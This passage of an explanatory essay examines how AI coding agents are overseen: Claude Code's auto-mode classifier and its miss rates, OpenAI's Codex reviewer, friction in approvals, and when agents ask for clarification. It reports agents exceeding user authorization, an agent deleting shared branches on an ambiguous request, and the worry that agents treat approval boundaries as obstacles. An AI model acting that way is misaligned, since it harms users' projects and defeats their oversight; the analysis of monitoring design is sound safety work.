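Participants spent little more than two minutes on their decisions, so the experiment could not test whether removing hundreds of prompts prevents fatigue. It does suggest that showing people fewer prompts does not automatically make them examine each one more closely, so designers who want closer examination probably have to change something else.

### Automatic screening

Auto mode sends most decisions to software instead of the user. Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those in the current project without a check, because version control lets the programmer review and reverse the edits. Most other actions go to a classifier, a language model that sees the user's messages and the proposed commands.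 It does not see the agent's explanations, which could lead it to approve something it should block.

The classifier has two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with a bias towards blocking. The second reasons more carefully about only the actions that the first flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized.

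| | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorized actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more unauthorized actions through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The system returns to asking a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm therefore usually makes the agent retry instead of interrupting a person. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the classifier would correctly block about eight of every 10,000 actions and needlessly block about 40. A person who had to answer those 48 alerts might start to ignore them, but repeated alerts don't have that effect on software.

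OpenAI's system for Codex is similar. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, Codex found a safer alternative after four of the seven denials and asked the user about the other three. Interruptions thus fell from 720 to three. The reviewer caught 90.3% of the cases that OpenAI wrote to represent an overeager agent.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also don't account for how often sessions in each mode were flagged. For example, if 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto-mode sessions were flagged, about six manual sessions and seven auto-mode sessions would have involved such harm.

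### What screening gives up

When the classifier wrongly allows an action, no person sees it before it runs. The blogger Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. The testers missed 86.4%, nearly eight times as many. But if auto mode led people to run agents eight times as much, with the same share of dangerous actions, about as many dangerous actions would get through as before.

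Automatic screening may be worse than manual approval for someone who actually checks every command. Anthropic acknowledges this and advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure with auto mode. OpenAI's *Auto-review* similarly warns that its reviewer can make mistakes and examines only requests to cross a boundary.

Users who rely on an automated reviewer also lose some control over the standard for approving actions. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents often force a choice between frequent prompts and automated reviewers that offer little transparency or control. A programmer who approves each action at least knows who made the decision, even if it was careless, but one who relies on an opaque reviewer may not know why it allowed an action or how to make it stricter.

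### Friction at chosen points

Mitchell and colleagues propose making some approvals harder, so that people make a decision instead of clicking out of habit. Before a consequential action, the system could require explicit verification or ask the person what assumption their approval depends on. It could also have people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.

This overlaps with automatic screening, since Mitchell and colleagues also want to limit which actions need approval, let people review related actions together, and use automated checks where human judgment isn't needed. The two approaches differ mainly in how they handle the remaining prompts. The paper does not test its proposals, and it notes that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. People could also learn to answer a standard question as automatically as they click "approve".

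Adding friction to approvals is practical only if few actions trigger it. In OpenAI's snapshot, spending one minute on each of the 720 actions outside the sandbox would take 12 hours. Spending a minute on each of the three actions that the reviewer sent to the user would take only three minutes, but it would not catch any dangerous actions that the reviewer had approved.

It may be better to decide when to ask for approval based on how much harm an action could do, as well as whether the classifier objects. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agent actions on its public API were irreversible. At that rate, a person would have to confirm about 80 of every 10,000 actions, which is still a lot but far fewer than 720. The rate for Codex may differ.

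The errors Anthropic's classifier made suggest what to ask users at those points. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the history of a shared project. The user knows what they meant, which is information the classifier lacks. A prompt that asks whether they want to overwrite the shared history would use that knowledge better than one that shows a line of code and an "approve" button.

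Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors to check whether overseers catch them. Anthropic's tester study used much the same method. An organization could do this with harmless test prompts and give people a break when they miss several. It would also need to count how often they refused safe actions.

### When an agent should ask without being told to

An agent can also decide for itself to stop and ask. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

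In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out Anthropic's intentions for the model's values and behavior, Askell and Carlsmith give high priority to not undermining human oversight. But they do not equate this with doing whatever a user says, and they treat excessive caution as a real drawback, which would be hard to reconcile with an agent that asked about every step. They generally prefer judgment to fixed rules, except where errors are so serious that predictability matters more. This reasoning would support a firm rule on seeking approval for irreversible actions and let the model judge when to ask about routine ones.

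OpenAI's approach for Codex relies less on the working agent to judge when it needs approval. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent whose job is to finish a task may treat an approval boundary as another obstacle, so a separate agent should decide on approval. That reviewer considers what the user wanted and can approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested. Anthropic uses a separate classifier too, but it also trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous.

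Anthropic's usage data suggest that this training has some effect, since Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may still ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments. In the sessions that *SWE-chat* analyzed, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, a much lower rate than Anthropic had found.

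Like the Austin robotaxi, an agent asks only when it registers doubt. Anthropic describes an incident in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a project). The agent found branches on the shared server that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A rule requiring confirmation before deleting anything from a shared server would have stopped the agent. A better policy on asking about ambiguous requests might not have, because the agent did not treat the request as ambiguous.
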